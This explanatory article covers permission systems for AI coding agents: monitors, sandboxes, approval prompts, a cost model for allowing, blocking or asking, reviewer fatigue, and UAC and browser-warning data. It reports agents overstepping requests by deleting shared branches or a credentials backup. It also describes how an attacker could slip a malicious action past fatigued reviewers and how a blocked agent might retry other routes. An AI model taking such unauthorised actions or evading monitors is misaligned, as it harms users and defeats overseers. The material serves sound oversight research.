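# When automated monitors should block an AI agent and when they should ask a human

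## What happens when an AI agent needs permission

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to act on a user's behalf, such as by running commands, editing files, sending email or spending money. The user states a goal and the agent chooses the steps. Some steps can do damage, so most agents have a permission system that decides whether a step is allowed before the agent takes it. The system may consult a person, run an automated check, or do both. The best-documented permission systems are those of coding agents, especially Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and test software on a developer's computer.

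### From a request to a command

Suppose a developer types "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project. Developers keep local branches on their own machines and remote branches on a server the team shares. The developer hasn't said which kind to clean up or what counts as "old".

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which an agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of them, and issued a command to delete them. The model cannot delete anything by itself, because it only produces text. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (in this case the command line) and the exact command to run. Ordinary software around the model reads the tool call and carries it out. Permission systems act after the model proposes a command and before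 the software runs it.

A sandbox, a monitor or an approval prompt can block or delay that command. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. A monitor is an automated check that uses fixed rules or a second model to judge a proposed action before it runs. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. By default, Codex can edit files in the project folder freely, but it needs approval to write elsewhere or use the network. Deleting a remote branch requires the network, so the command would trigger a prompt under those settings.

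### Four possible responses

The simplest response is to let the command run. This doesn't delay the developer, but colleagues may lose work if the agent guessed wrong about the branches.

A monitor can instead block the command, stopping it without consulting a person. Anthropic's account supports a block in this case because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. The agent receives the refusal and may try the task another way, such as by deleting only local branches.

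The system can also escalate, or ask, which means it pauses the action until a person allows or refuses it. The developer sees a prompt that shows the command.

Finally, the command can run and someone can review it later. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported that OpenAI does this with its own staff's coding agents, using a monitor that reads each session after it ends and passes suspicious cases to people. The agent doesn't have to wait for a later review, but by then the branches are gone, so this option suits actions that somebody can undo. Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check because developers can inspect those edits afterwards through version control, which keeps a record of earlier versions of the code.

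When a monitor blocks an AI agent's action, the agent may then stop to ask the user, which matters for any comparison of blocking with asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran within the sandbox without review. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody. The proportions depend on how tightly an organisation restricts the sandbox.

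### Judging danger and judging intent

A developer who sees the prompt "Allow this command?" has to judge both whether the command is dangerous and whether it is what they want.

How dangerous a command is depends on what it does and its context, including whether a deletion is permanent, whether other people use the affected branches, and whether a script does something its name does not suggest. A monitor may judge this danger better than a person, since it can read a long script in full and look up facts about the project. The person often has little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show commands but not their effects on files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

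The developer's intent depends on what they meant by "old", which the command doesn't show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that some ambiguities are irreducible because no model, however capable, can produce information the user never supplied.

In an experiment with a similar tidying request, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four agents a folder with two pieces of junk, two project files and an old-looking backup that held the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four deleted the backup. They had completed the task as worded and would have passed a test of competence, but they lacked authorisation for the deletion. This is called overreach, which means action beyond what the user asked for or authorised. For scoring, Qu and colleagues use a stricter definition,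 under which an action counts if it falls outside what the request explicitly or implicitly authorised and also either changes something or reads from a sensitive location, such as a folder of access keys.

They also ran pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the request stated its limits. Claude Code overreached in 17.1% of the runs without stated limits and in none of the runs with them. So a good part of the overreach comes from requests that leave their limits out, and users can prevent that part by stating them, without any permission prompt.

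A monitor can hold an agent to the intent that the user has put in writing. Anthropic's monitor treats "don't push" as a reason to block, and it accepts consent only when the user names the specific thing that makes an action dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough to allow a force push, a command that overwrites shared history, unless the user also says which branch. Anthropic examined harmful actions that the monitor had let through and found that, in most of them, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark or approval as consent. The set of real cases was small, but the pattern is what one would expect from Wang and colleagues' argument.

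A person's better knowledge of what they intended helps only if the permission prompt makes the action's effect clear. A developer who sees a pattern-matching delete command may not realise that it reaches the shared server. The same developer could answer quickly if the prompt read "This removes 14 branches from the team's server, six of them created by colleagues". *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, concludes that permission systems should make consequences and reversibility clearer, and should separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

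### Who receives the question

Permission usually comes from the user who set the task, the only person who knows which branches the request was about. But the user may not have the authority to approve the action, since some of those branches may belong to other people. Organisations therefore involve others in the decision. OpenAI (2026) reports that its own staff can approve a Codex request once or for a whole session, but cannot override requirements that administrators set in advance. The security team gets involved afterwards, when a security alert fires. An AI system analyses the agent's logs, and the team uses that analysis to distinguish expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs a response.

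An organisation could also send live requests to an administrator or a security team, who would probably judge danger better than most users. But they would have to guess what "old" meant or ask the developer.

Sometimes nobody is available to answer a permission prompt, because a developer has started the agent from another program or left it to work overnight. The system then has to allow or deny each action it would otherwise ask about. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in its manual mode denies these actions unless the developer has approved them beforehand with a rule or connected another program to answer. In auto mode, the prompts return after three blocks in a row if a user is present. In an unattended run with no program connected to answer, the agent continues with the rest of its work without taking the refused action. Codex has a setting under which it never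 asks, and one of OpenAI's suggested combinations pairs it with a read-only sandbox.

### Terms for measuring a check

Three rates describe how well any check works. The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful. For a bank's fraud filter, this might be one card payment in 1,000. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the check stops. A filter that stops nine of every ten fraudulent payments has a catch rate of 90%, and the remaining 10% is its miss rate. The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that the check stops. If the filter declines one genuine payment in 100, its false-block rate is 1%.

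Suppose that ten out of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and a filter stops nine of them along with about 100 of the 9,990 genuine ones. About eleven in twelve of the stopped payments are then genuine, so a clerk who reviewed them with perfect care would release nearly all of them. The same holds for an agent's permission prompts. The approval rate, the share of all prompts that people approve, can be very high because people have stopped reading or because almost everything they see is fine, and the rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

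Three more terms describe the person asked for permission. Habituation is the fall in someone's response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence, as when residents stop looking out of the window at a car alarm that goes off every night. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more prompts. For example, a manager with a stack of expense claims may read the first few line by line and only glance at the fortieth. Rubber-stamping means approving without an evaluation that could have led to refusal. It does not require fatigue, since most people have done it with a website's terms and conditions, often on the first visit.

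### Permission designs in current agents

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users limit what it could access (to certain folders or networks, for example), and 14 accepted written policies, so most products combined at least two of these methods. The survey found no product that used a model to check actions against the user's intent, and Wang and colleagues based their argument that people are indispensable partly on that finding. Claude Code and Codex now both make such checks, so industry practice no longer supports the argument, though the point about missing information still holds.

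The most cautious design is to ask a human every time. Claude Code's manual mode stops for approval before most commands, file edits and network requests. The developer with the old branches would get a prompt for the deletion, but also for many harmless steps around it. Wang and colleagues estimate that one ordinary restructuring task can trigger dozens of prompts.

Standing rules reduce the number of requests that reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes one version, called an approval gate, in which the system first applies rules that forbid certain actions, then rules that allow certain actions, and sends the rest to a person. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much harm a mistake would do. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software around the model enforces such rules, whereas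 an instruction in the user's request only influences what the model attempts. But a rule can be worded too broadly. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any program, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had exactly that rule.

An agent can also ask for approval of a whole plan before it starts work. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project, writes out what it proposes to do and waits for the user's approval before it edits the code. If the agent had misunderstood a request, a plan that read "delete all remote branches older than six months" would show the user the mistake before it deleted anything. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of action prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), perhaps partly because a plan contains more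 to disagree with. When users approve a plan, Claude Code has them choose between manual approval and automated review for the commands that follow.

Automated review sends the permission prompt to a model. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this a "reviewer swap", in which a second agent answers in the person's place and the sandbox and approval policy stay the same. Anthropic began making its own version, auto mode, the default in August 2026. Current coding agents still combine automated review with standing rules, and both products return to the user after some refusals.

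The last design has no check. Each company offers a setting that turns off approval prompts. OpenAI's setting also removes the sandbox, and OpenAI labels it "not recommended". Anthropic's setting still holds back a few actions, such as commands that would erase a user's whole home folder, unless the user turns off that protection too.

These designs differ mainly in how often they ask a person, and asking more often does not by itself make a design safer. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a permission interface is useful only when it changes what the agent ends up doing. Someone who approves every prompt catches no harmful actions, so the prompts only add delay. Interruptions are justified only for the kinds of action where people refuse harmful or unwanted actions noticeably more often than they refuse others. People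 must also improve on the monitor's decisions, either by stopping some harmful or unwanted actions it would have allowed or by allowing some useful ones it would have blocked.

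## The costs that decide between allowing, blocking and asking

One way to decide whether an interruption is justified is to calculate the expected loss from allowing an action, blocking it and asking a human about it, then choose the option with the smallest expected loss. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The calculation needs six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
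|---|---|
| p | the probability that the proposed action is harmful |
| H | the cost of the harm if the action runs |
| B | the cost of blocking a harmless action |
| c | the cost of asking, including the person's time and the agent's wait |
| d | the person's catch rate |
| f | the person's false-block rate |

### Three expected losses

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful. Allowing the action causes a loss, H, only if it is harmful, so the expected loss is pH. Blocking it causes a loss, B, only if it is harmless, so the expected loss is (1 − p)B.

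Asking incurs a loss of c whatever the answer. The chance that the action is harmful and the person misses it adds p(1 − d)H, and the chance that the action is harmless and the person refuses it adds (1 − p)fB. The expected loss of asking is therefore c + p(1 − d)H + (1 − p)fB.

If a monitor cannot ask a human, it only has to compare the first two losses, which are equal when p = B/(H + B). It should allow the action when p is below that value and block it when p is above.

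Asking gains on allowing as p rises, and loses ground to blocking. If asking is ever the best choice, then, it must be best at the point where allowing and blocking tie. At that point each of them costs HB/(H + B), while asking costs c + (1 − d + f) × HB/(H + B). Asking wins there only if

c < (d − f) × HB/(H + B)

At the point of greatest doubt, a perfect answer that took no time or effort to get would save HB/(H + B). A real person's answer saves only d − f of that amount, where d is the share of harmful actions the person refuses and f is the share of harmless ones. Asking someone who refuses 5% of both saves nothing, however little time or effort the prompt takes.

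HB/(H + B) is always smaller than B, and d − f cannot exceed 1, so asking is never best when blocking a harmless action costs no more than asking about it. Raising H doesn't change this, because the right-hand side approaches (d − f)B as the harm grows but never exceeds it. Severe harm is a reason not to allow an action, but blocking also prevents that harm and doesn't rely on a person paying attention.

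When the condition holds, a monitor should ask if the estimated probability of harm is between two thresholds. The lower one, above which the monitor should ask instead of allowing, is the escalation threshold, (c + fB)/(dH + fB). The upper one, above which the monitor should block, is ((1 − f)B − c)/((1 − d)H + (1 − f)B).

### A worked example

The times in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose harm takes 1,000 minutes of work to repair (about two working days), a mistaken block wastes five minutes, and a prompt takes one minute. Suppose also that the person refuses 3% of harmless actions.

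With a careful reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions, asking is best when p is between about 0.13% and 3.7%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured among paid testers, the right-hand side of the condition drops to about 0.53 minutes, less than the one minute a prompt takes. Asking is then never best, and the monitor should block whenever p is above 0.5%.

| Probability of harm | Allow | Block | Ask, 90% catch rate | Ask, 13.6% catch rate |
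|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | **0.50** | 5.00 | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| 1% | 10.00 | 4.95 | **2.15** | 9.79 |
| 10% | 100.00 | **4.50** | 11.14 | 87.54 |

The figures are expected losses in minutes, with the lowest in each row in bold. In the 1% row, asking the inattentive reviewer leads to almost as high a loss as having no check. In the 10% row, asking even the careful reviewer leads to a higher loss than blocking, because the reviewer misses one harmful action in ten and harmful actions are common enough for those misses to outweigh the benefit of asking.

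With these values, a reviewer has to catch about 23% of harmful actions before a prompt is worth sending. This threshold is low, and quicker prompts would lower it further. If a prompt took 30 seconds instead of a minute, it would just be worth asking the reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, but only about actions very close to the 0.5% line.

### The reject option and learning to defer

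A version of this rule comes from pattern recognition research that predates AI agents. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for when a system should decline to classify a doubtful case, which is called the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs c, the system should decline whenever the probability of either class lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it would decline when that probability is between 20% and 80%.

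The formulas above give exactly this band if both kinds of mistake are equally bad (H = B = 1) and the reviewer is perfect (d = 1, f = 0). The band disappears once c reaches one half, because a coin toss is then no worse than declining.

Chow's penalty for declining is fixed, so it makes no difference who receives the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that fixed penalty with the reviewer's actual errors and called the result learning to defer. They proved that the reject option is the special case in which the reviewer does equally well on every example. In their example, a model that detects skin cancer is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment. Under the reject option, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide, however unsure it is. Conversely, a doctor with extra test results should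 get some cases about which the model is fairly confident.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a general formula for the combined loss of model and expert, which can include a penalty each time the model consults the expert. When all mistakes are equally bad and consulting carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer wherever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They also showed why it can be a mistake to train the model first and add the expert later. In their example, a simple model has to classify cases from two groups, and the expert already handles one group perfectly. If the model is trained alone, it compromises between the groups and does badly on both, whereas training that accounts for the expert lets it specialise in the other group.

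In an agent's permission system, d and f therefore depend on the kind of action as well as the person. A developer may almost always answer "did you mean the branches on the shared server?" correctly but be close to useless at reviewing a 200-line script. The monitor should ask about the branches but judge the script without asking, and the people building the monitor should focus on improving how it judges scripts.

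Recent rules for when an AI agent should ask for help differ in whether they account for the reviewer's reliability. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) have a model ask when its estimated chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the labour cost to the error cost. If a wrong answer costs four times as much as asking, the model should ask below 75%. This rule treats the human's answer as correct by definition, which is reasonable for their tasks (predicting people's recorded decisions) but not for a tired developer reviewing a shell command. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies junior AI agents that can hand work to a senior one, includes the senior's reliability in its rule. At the last step of a task, the junior should hand over if its estimated chance of success is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's reliability, γ the cost of asking and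 L the cost of failure. If the senior succeeds 70% of the time and asking costs 5% as much as failure, the junior should hand over when its estimate is below 65%.

### Estimating the probability of harm

All of these rules assume that p is known, but a real monitor has to estimate it. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the probabilities were fully known, and cites work showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are far from the true values. In the worked example, a monitor that estimates a 1% risk as 0.1% will allow the action. The expected loss is then ten minutes, compared with about two minutes for asking a careful reviewer.

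DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that a constant bias in the estimate always raises the expected cost. They then tested eight language models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. To separate each model's caution from its self-confidence, they told it how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases and looked for the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

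Training can easily fix some of this. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, the small model Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in essentially every test, including on a kind of task it had never seen. When it wasn't given the accuracy figure, it made up its own, and its score fell to about 84%. Newer models may estimate better, but these results suggest that estimating p is harder than doing the arithmetic.

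The base rate also affects p, as it did with the bank's fraud filter. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful (an assumed base rate), and the monitor has the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic reports for auto mode. The monitor will stop about eight of the ten harmful actions and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so roughly five in six blocks are mistakes.

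Under the example's costs, the monitor should block those 48 actions without first asking a person to look at them. A flagged action has about a 17% probability of being harmful, well above the 3.7% at which blocking becomes better than asking a careful reviewer. Blocking a flagged action has an expected loss of about four minutes, compared with about 18 for asking. The actions that the monitor passes have about a 0.02% probability of being harmful, so it should allow them, which leaves no actions to ask about.

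The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If only one in every 10,000 actions were harmful, the monitor would still stop 40 harmless ones, and a flagged action would have a 2% probability of harm, which is within the range where a careful reviewer is worth asking. Two organisations running the same monitor with the same error rates could therefore need different policies if their base rates differ.

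People may also disagree about what counts as harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three AI personas label 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them chosen to be hard. The cautious persona labelled 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI personas are a weak stand-in for human reviewers, but they disagreed mostly about how much risk to tolerate, and a better estimate of p will not settle that. An organisation has to settle it when it chooses a value for H.

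### What an approval rate can show

The other uncertain input is the person's catch rate. The most readily available figure on how people answer prompts is their approval rate. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's action prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex, though it grants that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands.

Such an approval rate is weak evidence of whether reviewers catch harmful actions. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 concerns a harmful action. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions and refuses 3% of harmless ones will approve 96.9% of all prompts. A reviewer who catches no harmful actions and also refuses 3% of harmless ones will approve 97.0%. A usage dashboard would not distinguish the first reviewer, who is close to ideal, from the second, who is worthless as a safeguard.

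If the share of prompts that are harmful is known, the approval rate can be used to calculate the largest share of harmful actions that people could have caught. For example, if one prompt in ten were harmful and people approved 97% of prompts, they would have caught at most 30% of the harmful actions. But few organisations know how many of their prompts are harmful, and if they had a reliable way of telling, they could use it as the monitor.

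Planted prompts avoid the problem. A researcher replaces an ordinary prompt with one that shows a harmful command, makes sure the command can't run, and records the answer. Every planted prompt is harmful, so the share that people refuse is the catch rate. If any attentive developer would recognise the command as dangerous, approving it is good evidence of rubber-stamping. If the command is obscure, the developer may have read it carefully and failed to understand it. The safeguard has still failed, but the remedy is a clearer prompt rather than a less tired reviewer.

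Such a test still needs harmless prompts, because a person who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well the person can tell harmful actions from harmless ones, from bias, which is how ready the person is to refuse when in doubt. A catch rate mixes the two together. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the theory measures them independently and works equally well for a person, a machine or both together.

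The usual measure of sensitivity is the distance between the catch rate and the false-block rate after both are converted to positions on a normal curve. That distance is about 3.2 standard deviations for the careful reviewer in the worked example (90% and 3%) and about 0.8 for the inattentive one (13.6% and an assumed 3%).

If the inattentive reviewer became much more suspicious without getting any better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, they could refuse about 65% of harmful actions, but also about 35% of harmless ones. Asking would become the best choice, but only when the probability of harm is between roughly 0.42% and 0.64%. Telling people to be more careful helps little because it mostly shifts their bias. A prompt that explains what the command will do can raise their sensitivity, which helps much more.

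Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to operators in cockpits, automated factories and power-plant control rooms, who check a process when an alarm goes off. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to best balance detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that the best threshold for the alarm and operator together is different, and depends on how the operator responds to alarms and how busy they are. They calculated that setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind could bring large gains.

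Their analysis also treats the alarm and the operator as partly correlated, since both rely on noisy signs of the same process. A developer and a monitor that read the same command are correlated in the same way, so an action that is hard for one to judge is likely to be hard for the other. In the formula, d should therefore be the person's catch rate on the actions that the monitor escalates, which may be well below their catch rate on harmful actions in general.

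### Tired reviewers and long queues

The loss formula treats each prompt as a separate event with a fixed d and c. In practice, people catch less when they see more prompts, as Anthropic found with its testers, so each extra prompt also increases the expected loss from later ones.

Extending the example shows how large that part can be. Suppose each prompt lowers the reviewer's catch rate by half a percentage point for the rest of the session, and 40 more prompts will follow, each with a 1% probability of harm. The expected extra loss is 40 × 0.01 × 0.005 × 1,000 minutes, or two minutes. The total expected loss from the prompt is then three minutes instead of one, and the range of harm probabilities in which a careful reviewer is worth asking shrinks from 0.13%–3.7% to about 0.35%–1.8%.

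*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) builds this effect into learning to defer. According to the paper, earlier methods assume that a person's accuracy never changes. The new method counts the cases it has already sent to the person and uses that count to decide whether to send another. In the simulations, the person's accuracy rises during a warm-up period, peaks and then falls with fatigue. On one set of images, it falls from a peak of 80–100% to a floor of 40–50%. The method beat the older ones on image-classification tasks across different splits of work between human and AI. However, the fatigue curves come from the psychological literature, and the experiment did not measure fatigue in real people.

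Turan ran a similar simulation for coding agents, in which the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 prompts, then loses two percentage points with each further prompt until the catch rate reaches 20%. When every action went to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent. Turan notes that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue. The 64% figure also doesn't apply to ordinary use, because two-thirds of the test actions were ones Turan had labelled as needing approval or a block. The simulation still shows that a system can ask too often even when nobody minds the interruptions. After about 63 prompts, the reviewer's catch rate would fall below the 23% needed to justify asking, given Turan's fatigue curve and the costs in the worked example.

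An attacker can exploit the same decline by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the system asked about 88% of routine actions, hiding the malicious action among 50 harmless ones gave it a 40% chance of approval. When the system asked about only 26%, the attacker needed around 100 harmless actions before the chance rose above zero.

Limited capacity also adds waiting time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to a queue of human experts. Under its rule, the system defers when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay that one more case will cause for everything behind it. The threshold therefore rises as the backlog grows, and an action worth asking about when the queue is short may not be worth asking about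 when it is long. Suppose an expert finishes a case every two minutes on average and each waiting case costs 0.1 per minute. By the paper's formula for clearing a queue, adding a case costs 0.2 when the queue is empty and 2.2 when ten cases are waiting.

Their experts are always right and never tire, so the results overstate how well people would do. The results also show another problem, which is that a system learns only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring one kind of question because early results looked good, it gets no further evidence that could correct it. Blocking creates a similar problem for a permission monitor, since nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have done any harm. This is a reason to review a sample of blocked actions afterwards, when no agent is waiting for the answer.

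Handing over a case takes time even without a queue. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that one class of chats passed from an AI agent to a person lasted 40.8% longer than comparable chats that a person had handled from the start. Human help was also much less effective once the customer had become upset, so the value of asking a person can depend on how early it happens.

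### Recoverable blocks and irreversible harm

The cost of a mistaken block, B, depends on what the agent does next. If a block ended the session, B would be large. In auto mode, the agent usually finds another way, so a mistaken block leads to what Anthropic calls "a single retry". If the retry takes less of people's time than a prompt would, B is below c, the cost of asking, and asking is never best.

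Some blocked agents ask the user anyway, as Codex did after three of the seven refusals in OpenAI's snapshot. The sample is tiny, but at that rate a block interrupts a person less than half as often as a prompt does. By the time the agent asks, it has already looked for a safer route, but the person may still make the wrong decision.

The formula gives a correct block a cost of zero, but a blocked agent that is set on a harmful goal can try again. If it tried three equally harmful routes and the monitor had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through 43% of the time. The true figure should be lower, because real attempts resemble each other and a monitor that stops the first will probably stop the next. Still, repeated blocks are evidence that something is wrong, so it is sensible to stop the agent and call a person after a few of them, as Claude Code does.

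Irreversibility raises H, which can shift the best decision from allowing to asking, and then to blocking. Take an action with a 1% probability of harm and the careful reviewer from the worked example. If a mistake loses only ten minutes because version control can undo it, the monitor should allow the action. At 1,000 minutes it should ask. At 100,000 minutes, with everything else unchanged, it should block, because the reviewer's one miss in ten would now do too much harm. The common advice to send irreversible actions to a person is right only when blocking them would also lose a lot of time. If a mistaken block lost 500 minutes, as it might for a software release that customers are waiting for, asking would again be best in the 100,000-minute case, at 1% and at any other probability from about 0.02% to 4.6%.

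Asking works best when the user knows something the monitor cannot find out. Suppose the monitor from the branch-deletion case estimates a 30% chance that the user meant only local branches. A wrong deletion would lose 1,000 minutes. A mistaken block would lose 60, because there is no other way to finish the job and the developer won't discover the unfinished work until after lunch. The prompt names the shared server and the colleagues whose branches would be deleted, so the developer answers correctly 99% of the time. The expected loss is then 300 minutes for allowing, 42 for blocking, and between four and five for asking.

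## Field data on permission and warning dialogs

Permission dialogs predate AI agents, and the makers of operating systems and browsers have recorded millions of users' answers to them. Refusal rates range from under 10% to over 90%, so users don't always click through. But a refusal rate measures how often users catch harmful actions only if every dialog concerns something harmful, and the records seldom show which ones did.

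### Windows User Account Control

Microsoft introduced User Account Control (UAC) in Windows Vista. When a program tries to change the system, for example by installing software, the screen switches to a protected display with a dialog where the user can approve or refuse the change. Ben Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the core of Windows, published figures on how people answered in *User Account Control*, a post on the company's "Engineering Windows 7" blog. The data come largely from customers who had volunteered to send usage reports.

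In Vista's first months, people met a UAC prompt in 50% of their sessions, measured from logon to logoff or for 24 hours at most. By August 2008, after the Service Pack 1 update, this had fallen to 33%. The number of different programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell much further, from 775,312 to 168,149. Much of the older software had demanded administrator rights without needing them, and its makers rewrote it, which improved safety whether or not anyone read the prompts.

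Prompts became rarer after the update, but home users with administrator accounts still approved 91% of them, compared with 89% in the original Vista. Fathi was concerned that people were answering out of habit. The approval rate doesn't show whether they were, but one of Microsoft's laboratory studies gives better evidence. Only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a UAC dialog, and some did not remember seeing one. With redesigned dialogs that showed where a file came from and whether Windows had verified its publisher, 83% could give those details. Fathi doesn't report how many people took part, or whether those who understood the dialog answered it differently.

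Most people also had the version of UAC whose prompts were easiest to approve. Approval takes one click on an administrator account, but a standard account requires an administrator's password or other credentials. Fathi found that 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights. All 45 people whom Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) studied and interviewed used an administrator account, and 91% did not know the benefits of a more limited one. The researchers concluded that 69% did not apply the UAC approach correctly. The 69% is not a miss rate, because the approach includes choosing a suitable account as well as answering prompts.

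Microsoft aimed to make Windows 7 prompt users less often. One customer had complained of being "asked if I want to do what I just told the computer to do". Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes a new default that stopped prompting when users changed Windows settings themselves but still prompted when other programs tried to make changes. Before Windows 7 went on sale, Microsoft promised 29% fewer prompts, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*.

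Microsoft also compared the two policies on an early build of Windows 7. DeVaan reports in *Update on UAC* that half of a group of ordinary users got the new default and half got a prompt for every system change. People found prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which happened in about 15% of sessions with the stricter setting and 4% with the new default. Microsoft then used the removals recorded by its Defender software to count how many people in each group had malware on their machines, and found no meaningful difference.

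This evidence is unusual because it measures harm instead of clicks, and it suggests that the extra prompts only added delay. But it is weak, because DeVaan gives neither the group sizes nor the infection rates, and the test could have missed a modest benefit. Something other than fatigue could also explain the result. DeVaan notes that clever malware avoids any operation that would trigger a prompt, in which case even an attentive user would have had nothing to refuse.

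### Browser warnings that most people obey

Browsers show a full-page warning when a site looks dangerous. Malware warnings are for sites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings are for sites that pose as other sites to steal passwords or other details. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that an encrypted connection leads to the right server.

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used Chrome's and Firefox's built-in reporting systems to record 25,405,944 browser security warnings, mostly in May and June 2013. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people bypassed.

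| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Firefox's SSL figure is the least certain because it comes from a test version and Akhawe and Felt recorded fewer than 11,000 SSL warnings in Firefox, compared with 16.7 million in Chrome.

Firefox and Chrome used the same list of malicious sites for their malware and phishing warnings, and the list had so few errors that turning back was almost always correct. The share of people who turned back is therefore close to the share of real threats that people caught. For malware, it was about 93% in Firefox and 77% in Chrome. People can be good at refusing when a warning is nearly always right and they miss only one page by refusing.

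The gap between the browsers may come partly from what each blocked without asking. When a well-known news site accidentally loaded an advertisement from a malicious address, Firefox silently blocked the advertisement and showed the rest of the page, so readers had no warning to dismiss by mistake. Chrome stopped the whole page and displayed a warning, which readers might disbelieve because they trusted the site. Akhawe and Felt think this is why Chrome's malware click-through varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week, while Firefox's stayed within one percentage point of its monthly average.

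SSL warnings are harder to judge. They can mean that somebody is intercepting the connection or that the site's owner has configured it badly, and the browser usually can't distinguish the two. Earlier research cited by Akhawe and Felt found that a fifth of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered a false warning, so users who click through may be careless or may have correctly judged the warning to be false.

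Part of the 37-point gap between Chrome's and Firefox's click-through rates comes from how the browsers handled these warnings. Firefox saved an exception once the user had made it, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. Her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, although she made the same choices. Chrome also blocked some important sites, such as PayPal, when their certificates failed, with no option to continue. People would probably have turned back from many of those sites anyway, so leaving them out of the count raised Chrome's rate by up to 15 points.

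The number of clicks seems to have mattered less. Firefox required three clicks to bypass an SSL warning and Chrome only one, but about 85% of Firefox users who reached the last step completed it. Bypassing a malware warning took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet Chrome users still clicked through more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see the warning and that extra clicks rarely change it.

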